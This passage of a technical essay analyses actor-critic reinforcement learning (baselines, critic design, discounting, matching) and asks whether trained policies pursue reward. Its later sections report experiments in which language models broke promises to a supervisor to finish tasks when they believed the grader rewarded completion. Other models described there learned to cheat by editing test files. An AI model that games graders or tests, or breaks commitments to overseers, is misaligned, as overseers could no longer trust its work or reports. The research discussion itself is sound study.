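This outcome follows from Jørgensen and colleagues' definitions, but their formulas exclude it by making both entries exact. An exact table is one of the critic's best responses, but choosing it means assuming that the critic is right about an action it has never observed. Their Appendix D also restricts the actor's policy to always taking action 0 or always taking action 1, so the actor cannot occasionally try the other action.

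Exploration removes the bad outcome. Suppose the actor has to take each action at least 5% of the time. If the actor prefers action 0, the critic's expected error is 0.95 times its error on action 0 plus 0.05 times its error on action 1. However small its weight, the second term is smallest when the entry for action 1 is 0.76, so only the exact table minimises the expected error. The actor then prefers action 1 and takes it 95% of the time. The probability of a reward is 0.95 × 0.76 + 0.05 × 0.27, or about 0.74, which is about 0.02 lower than if the actor always took action 1.

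Any exploration rate above zero is enough in principle, but the correction takes longer at lower rates. If the critic's step size is 0.2, two tries of action 1 raise its entry from 0.1 to 0.34 on average, which is enough to change the actor's preference. An actor that tries action 1 in 5% of rounds needs about 40 rounds for two tries, and one that tries it in 0.1% of rounds needs about 2,000. A softmax actor gives every action a probability above zero, but that probability can become so small that the actor never tries the action during training.

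An actor that doesn't explore can also end up trying action 1 by chance. The critic's estimate for action 0 changes every round, and five unrewarded rounds in a row would lower it from 0.27 to 0.09, at which point the actor would try action 1. The chance that any given five rounds are all unrewarded is about 21%. With a step size of 0.02, the estimate would be much steadier, and lowering it as far would take 50 unrewarded rounds in a row.

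### Agents that anticipate each other

Jørgensen and colleagues' two agents with a shared utility can get stuck in a similar way, unless each assumes that the other will adapt to its choice. This way of choosing, called *first-mover rationality* in their Appendix C, requires a belief model that lists the other agents and each one's utility. If both agents are first movers with accurate beliefs, the single agent is a strong abstraction of the pair.

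We can apply this definition to the actor and the critic, although the paper does not. A first-mover actor expects the critic to correct the entry for whichever action the actor takes. It therefore compares the corrected values, 0.27 and 0.76, and takes action 1, even if the current table contains 0.1 for that action. This avoids the low-reward outcome without any exploration.

Foresight in the critic is less helpful. A first-mover critic accounts for the actor following its table, so it steers the actor towards the action whose reward is easier to predict. In this game that happens to be the better action, action 1, which has an expected squared error of 0.1824, against 0.1971 for action 0. If action 0 earned a reward with probability 0.1 instead of 0.27, its error would be 0.09, and the critic would steer the actor to action 0 even though it is the worse action.

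An ordinary actor's updates do not account for how the critic will change in response. Engineers can get part of the effect of accounting for this by making the critic learn much faster than the actor, so that the critic has nearly adapted to each policy before the actor changes it.

### Why a wrong baseline does not bias the actor

A critic that serves only as a baseline can be wrong about everything without changing the average update. The earlier table gave an example of this, and the general proof takes only a few lines. Let π(a) be the probability of action a, θ one of the actor's parameters and b the baseline. After action a and reward R, the actor changes θ in proportion to

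(R − b) × (slope of ln π(a) with respect to θ)

To find the average contribution of b, we multiply by the probability of each action and add up:

−b × Σ π(a) × (slope of ln π(a))

The slope of ln π(a) is the slope of π(a) divided by π(a). The two factors of π(a) cancel, which leaves −b times the sum of the slopes of all the probabilities. The probabilities always add up to 1, so their slopes add up to 0, and b drops out. The argument applies in each state separately, so the baseline may differ from state to state.

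The baseline b must not vary with the action. If it did, it would not drop out of the sum over actions, and the actor would learn to increase R − b(a) instead of R. For example, if the baseline were the exact Q-value of the chosen action, the actor's average update would be zero and it would learn nothing, even though the critic was perfect. Bootstrapping causes a related problem because the critic's prediction for the next state depends on the action that led there, so errors in that prediction do not cancel.

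The proof also covers only the average update from a given policy, but a learner takes one update at a time. With the baseline of 1000 from the earlier table, an actor that first picks A lowers A's score by 199.8 and raises B's by the same amount. The probability of A is then about 10⁻¹⁷³, and the actor will pick B for the rest of training. If it first picks B, it will pick A from then on. So half of all runs end on the worse action, even though the average update was correct.

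### What the critic has to represent

When the actor learns from Q-values, it matters much more what the critic gets wrong. The starting point is the *policy gradient theorem*, which gives the slope of expected reward J with respect to the actor's parameters. The slope is the average, over the states and actions that the current policy produces, of

Q(state, action) × (slope of ln π(action in that state))

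A change in policy also changes which states the actor reaches. The theorem shows that the Q-values of the current policy already account for this, so no separate term is needed.

In the one-step game, let p be the probability of action 1, and let θ be the difference between the two scores. The slope of ln π is 1 − p for action 1 and −p for action 0, so the theorem gives

p × 0.76 × (1 − p) + (1 − p) × 0.27 × (−p) = 0.49 × p × (1 − p)

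At p = 0.5 this is 0.1225. The separate values 0.76 and 0.27 have disappeared, and only their difference of 0.49 remains.

An actor with n parameters uses the Q-function only through n averages, one for each parameter, so the critic doesn't have to learn the whole Q-function. Konda and Tsitsiklis (1999) turned this observation into a rule for designing critics. The critic needs as features the slopes of ln π with respect to each of the actor's n parameters, or a richer set from which one can build them. The full proofs are in the journal version, *On Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2003).

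In the one-step game, the critic needs only a single number, r. It estimates r × (1 − p) for action 1 and −r × p for action 0, and the best fit is r = 0.49. At p = 0.5 its estimates are 0.245 and −0.245. These are poor predictions of reward, and one is negative although the reward never is. Yet putting them into the theorem gives exactly the right slope, 0.1225. An actor can therefore increase expected reward with a critic that is wrong about every action, as long as the errors do not affect the comparisons used to update the actor's parameters.

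The critic also has to keep up with the actor, because its estimates describe the current policy and go out of date whenever the policy changes. Konda and Tsitsiklis require both step sizes to shrink over time, and the actor's to shrink faster. For instance, the critic's step size at update k could be 1/k^0.6 and the actor's 1/k. The actor's step size is then about 6% of the critic's after 1,000 updates and 0.4% after a million. Eventually the policy changes so slowly relative to the critic's updates that it is effectively constant while the critic learns.

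Konda and Tsitsiklis assume, among other conditions, that the critic is linear in its features and that the actor gives every action some probability in every state. They prove that if the critic doesn't bootstrap, the slope of the objective comes arbitrarily close to zero again and again during training. If the critic does bootstrap, they prove only that the slope repeatedly falls below a chosen threshold, which can be as small as desired if the critic bootstraps little enough.

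The slope can be zero even when the reward is below its maximum, as the example of the actor with the dial showed. In the one-step game, the slope of 0.49 × p × (1 − p) is also almost zero when p is almost zero, so an actor that nearly always takes the worse action nearly meets the criterion. With exact updates, it would still move towards action 1, but extremely slowly.

Later proofs cover more kinds of critic. *Decision-Aware Actor-Critic with Function Approximation and Theoretical Guarantees* (Vaswani, Babanezhad and colleagues, 2023) allows any critic, including a large neural network, but reaches a weaker conclusion. Its algorithm gets only near a point with zero slope, and the larger the critic's error, the further from that point it may end up. The paper also works out how small the error must be to guarantee that the next update raises the reward. In the simplest case, the error in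 the estimated slope has to be smaller than the estimated slope itself.

For the one-step game, this means the critic's entries must differ in the right direction by more than half the true difference of 0.49. A table with 0.27 and 0.6 meets this condition, while a table with 0.27 and 0.4 does not. The second table still gives action 1 the higher value, and a small enough step would still raise the reward, so failing the condition only removes the guarantee.

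### Accurate critics and useful critics

Engineers usually train the critic to minimise its average squared error. Vaswani and colleagues show that a critic with the smallest error it can achieve can still lead the actor to the wrong action. Their example is a *two-armed bandit*, a choice between two slot machines. Arm 1 always pays 2 and arm 2 always pays 1. The critic has a single adjustable number ω and predicts −2ω for arm 1 and ω for arm 2. It needs ω = −1 to be right about arm 1 and ω = 1 to be right about arm 2, so it can't be right about both.

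The squared error weights each arm by how often the actor pulls it. If the actor pulls arm 1 one time in ten, the error is smallest at ω ≈ 0.38. The critic then predicts −0.77 for arm 1 and 0.38 for arm 2, so the actor shifts towards arm 2. As arm 1 becomes rarer, its payout has less effect on ω, which approaches 1, and the actor ends up always pulling arm 2, the worse arm.

Vaswani and colleagues say that this happens whenever the actor's initial probability p of pulling arm 1 is below 2/5. But minimising the squared loss as they state it gives ω = (1 − 5p)/(1 + 3p), so the critic favours the wrong arm only when p is below 1/5. The example works with either threshold.

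They replace the squared error with a loss derived from a lower bound on the actor's next reward. In the bandit, this loss is zero when the critic misjudges both arms by the same amount, which happens at ω = −1/3. There, the critic predicts 0.67 for arm 1 and −0.33 for arm 2. Both predictions are too low by 1.33, but the difference between them is correct, so the actor moves to arm 1.

| Critic at p = 0.1 | Prediction for arm 1 (pays 2) | Prediction for arm 2 (pays 1) | Average squared error | Arm the actor moves towards |
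|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on squared error | −0.77 | 0.38 | 1.11 | 2 |
| Trained on the new loss | 0.67 | −0.33 | 1.78 | 1 |

The new loss also treats overestimates and underestimates differently. When its trade-off parameter is 1 and the actor takes an action one time in ten, overestimating that action's value by 1 adds 0.059 to the loss, while underestimating it by 1 adds 0.035.

Vaswani and colleagues then tested three losses on two small grid worlds, using linear critics with 80, 60 or 40 features. In one, a walk along a cliff, all three losses did equally well with 80 features. With 60 or 40, the actor whose critic minimised the ordinary squared error settled on a worse policy, while the new loss always led to the best one. Training the critic on the squared error of *advantages*, which measure how much better an action is than the policy's average, almost always led to the best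 policy too. These tasks are small, and a large network has far more capacity than 40 features, but no network can represent every value in a complicated environment. Its critic still has to be more accurate in some places than in others.

The new loss also weakens the sceptical argument that no part of the system pursues reward, which relied on the critic being trained only for accuracy. With this loss, the critic and the actor are both trained to raise the same lower bound on reward, so the critic's training signal depends on how its errors would affect the actor's choices.

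### The missing discount factor

Even an exact critic does not ensure that the updates raise the reward, because most implementations leave out part of the policy gradient. When the objective is discounted reward, the policy gradient theorem discounts twice. The Q-values discount the rewards that come after an action, and a factor of γᵗ discounts the whole update for step t. With γ = 0.9, the update for step 20 should count about 12% as much as the update for step 0. Implementations that omit γᵗ give both updates full weight.

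Nota and Thomas (2019) proved in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?* that the shortened update is not, in general, the gradient of any function. Their example has two states. In the first, the actor moves on to the second state with probability p₁ and otherwise ends the episode. In the second, it earns a reward of 1 with probability p₂ and otherwise gets nothing.

One way to see the problem is to add up the climb around a closed loop. On a real hill, the ups and downs cancel by the time a walker is back at the start. According to the shortened update, raising p₁ a little gains γ × p₂ times the change, and raising p₂ gains p₁ times the change. Take γ = 0.9 and start with both probabilities at 0.2:

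1. Raise p₁ to 0.8. The climb is 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.108.
2. Raise p₂ to 0.8. The climb is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48.
3. Lower p₁ to 0.2. The climb is −0.9 × 0.8 × 0.6 = −0.432.
4. Lower p₂ to 0.2. The climb is −0.2 × 0.6 = −0.12.

The total is 0.036, although the policy is back where it began. No measure of how good a policy is could behave like this.

In that example the actor still learns the best policy, since both parts of the update always point towards more reward. Nota and Thomas therefore built a second example with a much worse result. Here a single parameter controls the actor, so it has to choose action 1 with the same probability p in every state.

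| Stage of the episode | Reward after action 1 | Reward after action 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First choice | +1 | −1 |
| Second choice | −2 | +2 |
| Later, as a result of the second choice | +100 | −100 |

Always choosing action 1 earns 99 in total, and always choosing action 2 earns −99. With γ set to 0, the discounted objective counts only the reward from the first choice, and action 1 is still best. But the shortened update gives both choices full weight. The first choice pushes p up by 2p(1 − p) and the second pushes it down by 4p(1 − p), so p falls at every step. The actor ends up always choosing action 2, which gives the lowest possible discounted reward and total reward.

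Every Q-value in this example is exact, and there is no noise. Nota and Thomas chose γ = 0 for simplicity and say similar examples are possible with values such as 0.99 if the episodes are long enough. The example only works if the actor behaves alike in different states, which is common when a network generalises or when the actor can't tell the states apart.

They then examined eight popular algorithms, including A2C, PPO, DDPG, TD3 and SAC. All eight leave out the factor, and only one of the eight papers points this out. In a revision from October 2026, they stress that their theorem doesn't automatically apply to the complete algorithms. PPO, for example, optimises a substitute objective for each batch of data, and SAC reuses old experience and adds a bonus for randomness. They leave open why omitting the factor works so well in practice.

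In *A Deeper Look at Discounting Mismatch in Actor-Critic Algorithms*, Zhang, Laroche and colleagues (2020) found that discounting in the critic helped even when the goal was total undiscounted reward. Most engineers judge their systems by that goal, under which the actor's update is correct and the critic's discount is a mistake. When the researchers trained PPO on simulated robots, with 30 runs for each setting, the critic's best discount factor was always below 1, and a factor of 1 usually lowered performance.

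One reason is that distant rewards are noisy. To check whether there was another, Zhang and colleagues gave the critic extra samples of what could happen next, which should make its training targets less noisy. The extra samples had roughly the expected effect with a discount factor of 0.99, but with a factor of 1 they made performance significantly worse in four of six tasks. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a critic that must predict very far ahead learns a poorer internal representation, and so makes worse predictions about states it hasn't trained on.

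They also tested the case where discounted reward is the goal. In tasks where the reward changed sign after a certain time step, the update with the missing factor restored did better than the usual one. A later paper, *On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods* (2022), treats the usual update as a biased approximation to the slope of undiscounted reward. The usual update therefore does not exactly follow the slope of either discounted or total reward, and anyone who says such a system maximises reward should specify which one they mean.

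### Bonuses and pessimism

Some methods, such as SAC, deliberately train the actor to maximise reward plus a bonus for randomness. In the one-step game with a bonus weight of 0.2, the best policy under this combined objective takes action 1 about 92% of the time. It earns a reward with probability 0.72, compared with 0.76 for always taking action 1.

Other methods train several critics and lower the value of an action when the critics disagree about it. *On the Theory of Risk-Aware Agents* (2023) points out that this doesn't lead to the optimal policy unless the disagreement is zero everywhere. For example, two critics might rate action 1 at 1.3 and 0.22, which average to the correct value of 0.76, while both rate action 0 at 0.27. An actor that uses the lower rating, as in TD3, prefers action 0. If it then stops trying action 1, the critics get no new data that could reduce their disagreement.

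### Matching instead of maximising

Researchers have compared actor-critic learning with the choices of animals, and here too the system can settle on less than the best reward. In a typical experiment, an animal repeatedly chooses between two options that sometimes give food. Under a *variable ratio* schedule, each option gives food with a fixed probability, and animals learn to choose the one that gives it more often. Under a *variable interval* schedule, food becomes available at an option after a random time, whatever the animal does. Animals then tend to follow the *matching law*, meaning that the share of choices they give an option equals the share of food they get from it. An option that provides 70% of the food gets 70% of the choices, so a choice of either option yields the same amount of food on average.

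*The actor-critic learning is behind the matching law* (2008) argues that one actor-critic algorithm can produce both patterns. The paper also describes versions of the interval schedule in which matching yields less reward than the best available strategy, and finds that the actor-critic system still settles on matching.

Sakai and Fukai (2008), in *When Does Reward Maximization Lead to Matching Law?*, give the reason in a general form. They prove that an algorithm for maximising average reward ends in matching if it ignores how past choices affect the rewards available now. Suppose the actor chooses A with probability f, and that a choice of A pays a on average and a choice of B pays b. A simple actor's average update is proportional to f × (1 − f) × (a − b). It stops when a = b, which is the matching law, or when the actor chooses only one option. But if a and b themselves depend on f,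 the slope of total reward has two more terms:

a − b + f × (slope of a) + (1 − f) × (slope of b)

The actor leaves out the last two.

Matching can earn much less reward than the best policy. Suppose option A gives a reward with probability 0.9 − 0.8f, where f is the fraction of choices that go to A, because frequent visits deplete it. Option B always gives a reward with probability 0.3. Matching requires 0.9 − 0.8f = 0.3, so the actor chooses A 75% of the time and earns 0.3 per choice. Always choosing B would earn the same, while choosing A 37.5% of the time would earn the maximum, about 0.41. At the matching point, a critic that predicts 0.3 for both options is correct about both, so its predictions don't push the actor towards either. The error is to treat the reward probabilities as fixed properties of the options when they partly result from the actor's own policy. This problem can't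 arise in the one-step game, because nothing carries over from one round to the next.

Often the loss is small or zero. Suppose food arrives at A with probability 0.2 in each round and at B with probability 0.1, and stays there until the animal collects it. If the animal chooses at random with a fixed probability, it matches when it chooses A about 69% of the time. It then gets food in about 27% of rounds, and no other fixed probability does better. *The actor-critic learning is behind the matching law* reports that matching earns nearly the optimal reward in many practical situations. In such cases, an observer couldn't tell from the reward alone whether the system was maximising or matching.

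A critic that kept track of recent choices could in principle learn how they affect later rewards, and the actor could then do better than matching. Real animals don't match perfectly. In *Deviation from the matching law reflects an optimal strategy*, Iigaya, Ahmadian and colleagues analysed primates' choices in a foraging task where the payouts kept changing. They argue that departures from matching, which many researchers had interpreted as failures, come from learning over several timescales at once, which suits an uncertain, changing environment.

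## Whether the trained actor itself pursues reward

Engineers usually stop an actor-critic system's learning at some point, whereas an animal in a foraging task keeps learning for as long as it forages. They save the actor with its parameters fixed and discard the critic, which only helped calculate updates. People then use this frozen policy, for example to control a robot, but it may not pursue what the learning system pursued.

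### What remains when training ends

Kenton and colleagues generally do not count a frozen policy as an agent, because only retraining would change the policy. A frozen policy can still respond to what it observes. Suppose the one-step game includes a light that is green when state 1 is more likely to give a reward and red when state 0 is, and the actor saw both colours during training. It may have learned to take action 1 on green and action 0 on red. If so, when someone swaps the reward probabilities after training and the light turns red, the frozen actor switches to action 0 and gets a reward with probability 0.83, with no change to its parameters or its rule.

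Kenton and colleagues' procedure would classify this actor differently depending on whether the graph includes the light. With the light in the graph, the actor follows one unchanging rule, so the procedure finds no agent. Without it, the rule for choosing an action seems to change whenever the reward rule does, so the procedure finds one. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) makes a similar criticism, that the procedure can find an agent in a model with mechanism variables but none in essentially the same model without them. The paper instead proposes measuring degrees of goal-directedness by how well assuming a goal predicts behaviour. By such a measure, a frozen policy could count as somewhat goal-directed.

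A trained actor can earn the maximum reward without representing reward at all. Garcin and colleagues give the example of a program that inspects parts on an assembly line and accepts or rejects each one. It earns more reward for correct decisions, and the episode ends early if it accepts a defective part. The simplest actor that gets every decision right needs only two internal states, one for parts to accept and one for parts to reject. The critic needs many more, because it has to predict the reward still to come, which depends on how many parts are left.

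Garcin and colleagues' experiments with PPO on video games partly fit this picture. Compared with a shared network, the separate actor's network carried 20% less information about which level of a game the program was playing, and the critic's carried 35% more. Information linking one moment to the next fell by 96% in the actor's network and rose by 324% in the critic's. But information about future reward rose in both networks, by 41% for the critic and 37% for the actor. The actor's increase is surprising, since Garcin and colleagues describe value as the critic's speciality and argue that the actor doesn't need it. If the figure is right, a trained actor's network may carry a good deal of information about future reward, but that would not mean that the actor chooses actions for the sake of reward.

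### Turner's argument

Turner gives his reasons for doubting that it does in *Reward is not the optimization target*. His main example is an AI system that puts rubbish in a bin, after which a human presses a button that delivers the reward. We can set out his argument in five steps:

1. Reward changes a network by making the actions that led to it more likely in similar situations. It does not by itself create any thoughts about reward.
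2. The most direct way for a network to become motivated by reward is to make decisions for the sake of reward already, and to have those decisions reinforced.
3. Early in training, the network's decisions depend on things like rubbish and bins, so training strengthens its tendency to recognise rubbish and put it away.
4. A network that has come to value putting rubbish away, and understands the button, can foresee that pressing it would make it want to press the button again, and that less rubbish would then end up in the bin. It therefore has a reason to leave the button alone.
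5. So reward is unlikely to become the network's main goal.

Turner allows that intelligent systems may come to value reward to a lesser extent, as he thinks many people do. He also considers the objection that training selects for high reward and so must produce something that wants it. He answers that training selects just as strongly for whatever always accompanies reward. If the only goal in a maze is also the only red object, selecting for reward also selects for reaching red objects. Evolution selected for genetic fitness, but people do not generally aim to maximise it.

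He is not persuaded by mathematical proofs that a learner will find the policy with the most reward, because they require the learner to explore far more than any real system could. By the same reasoning, a person would inevitably travel across the world to take a very rewarding drug. But people can decide not to try the drug, and a sufficiently reflective AI system could likewise decide not to press the button.

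In the original version of the first step, Turner wrote that reward reinforces the computations that came before it. In November 2022 he noted that this is not true in general and rewrote the passage in terms of actions. To see why this matters, suppose the can-collecting robot's network produces two signals for each possible action, one if it expects the action to deliver a can and one if it expects the counter to register a reward. The actor multiplies each signal by a weight and adds the results to get the action's score. Both weights start at 0, so neither signal affects the first choice.

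Suppose the robot has two actions and happens to pick the one that delivers both a can and a reward of 1. With a baseline of 0.5 and a step size of 0.4, the update raises both weights from 0 to 0.1. This strengthens the weight on reward even though reward played no part in the decision. A network can become more motivated by reward without having acted for the sake of reward, as long as it predicts reward and the actor's weights can act on that prediction.

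If the two signals are equally strong, training gives them equal weight. If the robot later has to choose between a can without a reward and a reward without a can, it is equally likely to pick either. If the can signal is twice as strong, its weight also grows twice as fast, so cans contribute four times as much to the score. With contributions of 4 and 1, the robot picks the can about 95% of the time. In this example, Turner's conclusion depends on which signals the network has at the start of training and how strong they are.

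In September 2023, Turner added a note that the essay is about model-free policy gradient methods such as PPO and REINFORCE. Model-free methods learn what to do without learning to predict how the environment will respond. Turner had originally suggested that the main lessons held in general, so the note narrows the essay's scope. He had also written that he had not yet tried to analyse training that starts from a pretrained language model.

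### Does training favour reward over the task?

Paul Christiano disagreed with Turner in the comments. He argued that once a system understands the world well, a policy of choosing whatever it expects to be rewarded will tend to earn more reward than a policy of trying to complete the task. He therefore expected training to select the reward-seeking policy over time. He thought a system would keep trying to complete the task only if reward and task completion matched perfectly in practice, which he called an extremely strong condition.

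The robot example supports him. Suppose that in a few training situations the robot can either pick up a can that the counter misses or tap the counter without a can. A robot that prefers cans 95% of the time will still tap the counter in about one such case in 20. Each time it does, the update strengthens the reward signal and weakens the can signal. Ordinary situations, where cans and rewards go together, produce only tiny updates because the robot already chooses correctly almost every time. With enough training, the robot will come to prefer tapping the counter.

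Steve Byrnes, another commenter, replied that a capable system might prevent this. If it already cared about the task and understood how training worked, it could avoid situations where the action that earned the most reward was not the best one for the task, much as people avoid addictive drugs. Lukas Finnveden found this plausible if such situations were rare and easy to recognise, but less so if small differences between reward and task were everywhere. For example, when human raters supply the reward, a system can nearly always do slightly better by working out what they will like. Byrnes answered that other features of training might still favour the policy that earns slightly less. The robot in the example has no foresight, so it could not protect its preference for cans in the way Byrnes describes.

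Other commenters accepted much of Turner's reasoning but thought he had overstated his conclusion. Richard Ngo wrote that fewer researchers had made the mistake than Turner believed. Ngo suggested that people always specify whether they mean the target of the learning algorithm or of the policy it produces. Byrnes thought that reinforcement learning systems vary too much for confident claims about all of them.

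### Systems that predict reward when they act

A policy network usually doesn't receive reward as input. It receives observations and produces actions, and a separate part of the training program uses the reward to calculate how to change the network. Standard PPO works this way, although if the actor and critic share a network, learning to predict reward also shapes the layers that the actor uses.

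This is less true of systems that plan. MuZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, chooses moves by using a learned model to search possible continuations for those with high predicted rewards along the way and a high predicted value at the end. Engineers can't discard the value function after training, because the program needs it to choose a move. Any planner has to rely on predictions, as the person choosing a restaurant does, so MuZero's reliance on them doesn't show that it is indifferent to reward. One could still say that it pursues a high predicted score and not reward itself, just as the actor in the one-step game pursues a high entry in the critic's table.

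AlphaGo, DeepMind's earlier Go program, also played simulated games out to the end and combined their results with its value function's estimates, so its calculations used the actual rule for winning. If someone had changed that rule in the simulator, the results would have changed without any retraining. Turner's later note excludes planners of both kinds.

### A frozen network that learns from reward

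His restriction does not exclude a policy that receives past rewards as part of its input. In the comments, Wei Dai described how such a policy might become a reward maximiser. A curious policy would notice that a number in its input depended on its behaviour, and might consider trying to raise it. Training would then strengthen whatever made it decide to try.

Quintin Pope objected that training can't reinforce a decision the network never makes. The robot example shows that the network doesn't always have to make the decision first, because the weight on the reward signal grew before the signal had influenced any choice. Turner himself replied that simpler motivations learned earlier might leave little for the update to strengthen. The example supports this too, since the average update is about 25 times smaller when the robot chooses correctly 99% of the time than when it chooses correctly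 half the time.

In *Learning to reinforcement learn*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016) studied a network that does receive its past rewards. They used advantage actor-critic, the baseline design, to train a recurrent network, which carries an internal state from one step to the next. The network chose repeatedly between two slot machines. Each episode had 100 choices and a new pair of machines, with payout probabilities drawn at random between 0 and 1. At each step the network received its last action, the reward for it and the step number. After 20,000 training episodes, the researchers set the learning rate to zero and tested the network on 300 new episodes.

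The frozen network learned which machine was better in each new episode. It lost less reward to bad choices than Thompson sampling and UCB, two standard hand-designed methods, though more than the optimal method, Gittins indices. These results are averages over the best five of 100 randomly chosen training settings, so a typical run may do worse. When Wang and colleagues removed the reward from the network's input, it did no better than chance.

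A fixed rule can learn in this way because past rewards work like the coloured light. In one version of the task, one machine paid out with probability 0.75 and the other with probability 0.25, and the network had to find out which was which. Each machine starts with a 50% chance of being the better one. If the first pull of machine 1 earns nothing, its chance falls to 25%, so the network should switch to machine 2. A rule that counts the evidence for each machine can find the better one in most episodes without the rule itself changing. Always choosing the same machine would earn only 0.5 per pull on average, so training favours the rule that uses past rewards.

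In another test, the network gave up immediate reward to get more later. One of 11 machines paid 5, nine paid 1, and the last paid between 0.1 and 1, with the exact amount indicating which machine paid 5. Each episode lasted five pulls. The frozen network first pulled the last machine, which pays 0.55 on average, although a random guess among the others would average 1.4. It then pulled the machine that paid 5 for the remaining four pulls, for an average total of 20.55. Trying the other ten machines in turn until it found the best one would earn about 11 on average.

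A third test closely resembles the one-step game. The network's first action led to one of two states, with probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25 for one action and the reverse for the other. One state gave a reward with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1, and the state with the higher probability changed at random between episodes. When an action led to its less likely state and earned a reward there, the frozen network tended to choose the other action next. This was a better rule than repeating the rewarded action, because the other action was more likely to lead back to the rewarding state.

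The frozen network therefore adapts to a change in how states lead to reward, much like the single agent that Jørgensen and colleagues put in place of the actor and critic. The probabilities linking actions to states stayed the same in every episode, so we can't tell from this test whether the network would also adapt if they changed. Wang and colleagues caution that something other than planning with a model of the task could explain this pattern of choices.

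In *RL²*, Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) similarly found that a recurrent network trained by reinforcement learning performed close to human-designed algorithms on new problems. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) reproduces some of Wang and colleagues' analyses, also with an actor-critic method and parameters that stay fixed within an episode.

These experiments are a clear exception to the claim that a frozen actor can't adapt to get more reward. They also fall within Turner's restriction to model-free policy gradient methods, since they use advantage actor-critic. But they don't show that the network is a reward optimiser in his sense, because a slot machine offers no task apart from the reward. They also don't show whether the network pursues the payout or the number it receives as input. If a tester always reported a reward of 1 for the worse machine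 and 0 for the better one, the frozen network would presumably settle on the worse machine. It would then be pursuing a high input number, which matched the reward during training but not in this test.

### Rewards in a language model's prompt

Some researchers think that language models can do something similar without special training. In *Reward Is Enough*, Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) gave a model a task, scored its answer and then asked again with all its earlier answers and their scores in the prompt. The answers improved as the prompt grew, although the model's parameters stayed the same. They conclude that language models can optimise a numerical reward while in use.

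Better answers alone don't show that the scores caused the improvement. In *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026) tested this with six models on four benchmarks. The models improved almost as much with flipped, random or no scores as with the real ones, even when the prompt told them to explore or to reason about the rewards. Including earlier attempts in the prompt helped, but shuffled or corrupted attempts helped as much as real ones.

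By contrast, the performance of Wang and colleagues' slot-machine network fell to chance without its reward input. That network could do well only by using past rewards, so it learned to use them during training. A language model can often improve an answer for other reasons, such as seeing examples of the expected format. Kwon and colleagues studied only the simplest method, in which the model sees the raw attempts and scores, so other ways of presenting rewards might work better. For now, better answers over several scored attempts are weak evidence that a language model is pursuing the score.

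### When a language model's grader and developer disagree

A language model might still have learned to pursue reward during its training, even if it makes little use of scores in a prompt. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested this on copies of o3, OpenAI's reasoning model, saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run aimed at capabilities, without safety training. In such training, an automated grader scores the model's outputs. A model that pursues the grader's approval will behave the same way as one that pursues what its developers intend whenever the grader and the developers agree.

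To separate the two motives, the researchers changed what the model believed. They wrote thousands of fictional documents, such as news articles and internal memos, and trained two copies of the same model, each on a different set. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other set swapped these preferences. The documents described only the preferences and never showed an AI system acting on them.

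Both copies then took a programming test in which they had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that they needed to finish the task. The table shows how often they broke the promise, in about 300 attempts per condition.

| Stage of o3's training | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

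The late model had broken the promise about as often before it read any documents, so the main effect came from the belief that the grader rewarded honesty. When it held that belief, it usually left the task unfinished, against the leadership's stated wishes. This comes close to Turner's definition of a reward optimiser, which would choose getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports to regulators, showed a similar pattern.

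Højmark and colleagues tested whether the late model had simply absorbed the documents better, using harmless matters of programming style such as single or double quotation marks. They set the grader against users, the leadership and a fictional European law, and also set these three against each other. During training, the model increasingly sided with the grader, while its choices in the comparisons without the grader changed much less. If the model had simply become better at absorbing documents, all the comparisons should have been affected.

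Højmark and colleagues also tested the method on models whose preferences they had set by training each one to please the grader, users or the leadership. The method mostly identified whom each model had been trained to please, but the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader on three of the four tests. They attribute this more to that model's training than to the method, partly because the original model already favoured the grader.

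Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained two further models by reinforcement learning on programming tasks. Both had learned to cheat by editing the files that tested their code. One was based on OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. The belief that the grader preferred a certain style changed how often this model used that style by 86 percentage points, compared with 33 before the training. In the other model, based on Kimi K2.5, the effect rose only from 2 points to 15.

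The results for o3 come from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks, so other models may behave differently. Training on the documents may also have changed the models in unintended ways. The method can't distinguish a model that values reward for its own sake from one that pleases the grader as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to its own goals. It is also unclear whether o3's training used a learned critic, so the results are evidence about reinforcement learning on language models in general, not about actor-critic methods specifically.

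This counts against Turner's prediction, though it fits much of his reasoning. He expected reward to remain a minor motive because early decisions in training would not be about reward. But a language model has learned about graders and tests from text before reinforcement learning begins, so it can reason about them from the start, and training can then reinforce that reasoning. In Højmark and colleagues' tests for reward-seeking, the early and late o3 models explicitly reasoned about a grader in 30 to 32% of the transcripts. They also cite a report by Anthropic on its model Claude Fable 5, in which suppressing the model's internal representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its reward in training. In terms of the robot example, a language model's signal for reward may be strong before the first update.

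## Other goals that fit the same behaviour

Højmark and colleagues could not tell whether o3 valued the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else. A similar doubt remains about the one-step game, even though we know all its rules. Proposition 17 shows that the actor and an exact critic together behave like an agent with reward as its utility, but it doesn't rule out other utilities. We learn little from calling the pair a reward maximiser if many other goals would lead to the same choices.

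### Goals that predict little

The easiest alternative goal to construct is a constant utility function, which every policy maximises. Such a goal can't be used to predict behaviour, so Jørgensen and colleagues added the condition that a non-trivial agent must behave differently in at least two contexts.

Suppose an experimenter runs four versions of the game: the original, one with the state probabilities swapped, one with the reward probabilities swapped, and one with both swapped. There are 2⁴ = 16 possible patterns of actions across the four versions. If the utility is the reward, the only possible pattern of actions is 1, 0, 0, 1. A constant utility allows all 16. The non-triviality condition rules out the two patterns in which the action never changes, so a constant utility still fits the other 14.

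Jørgensen and colleagues connect the constant utility to a result from inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer a reward function from behaviour. They cite Ng and Russell (2000) and Skalse and Abate (2024) for the result, which is that behaviour does not generally identify the reward function. Some of this ambiguity is harmless. For example, doubling every reward in the one-step game, or adding 5 to each, would not change any choice.

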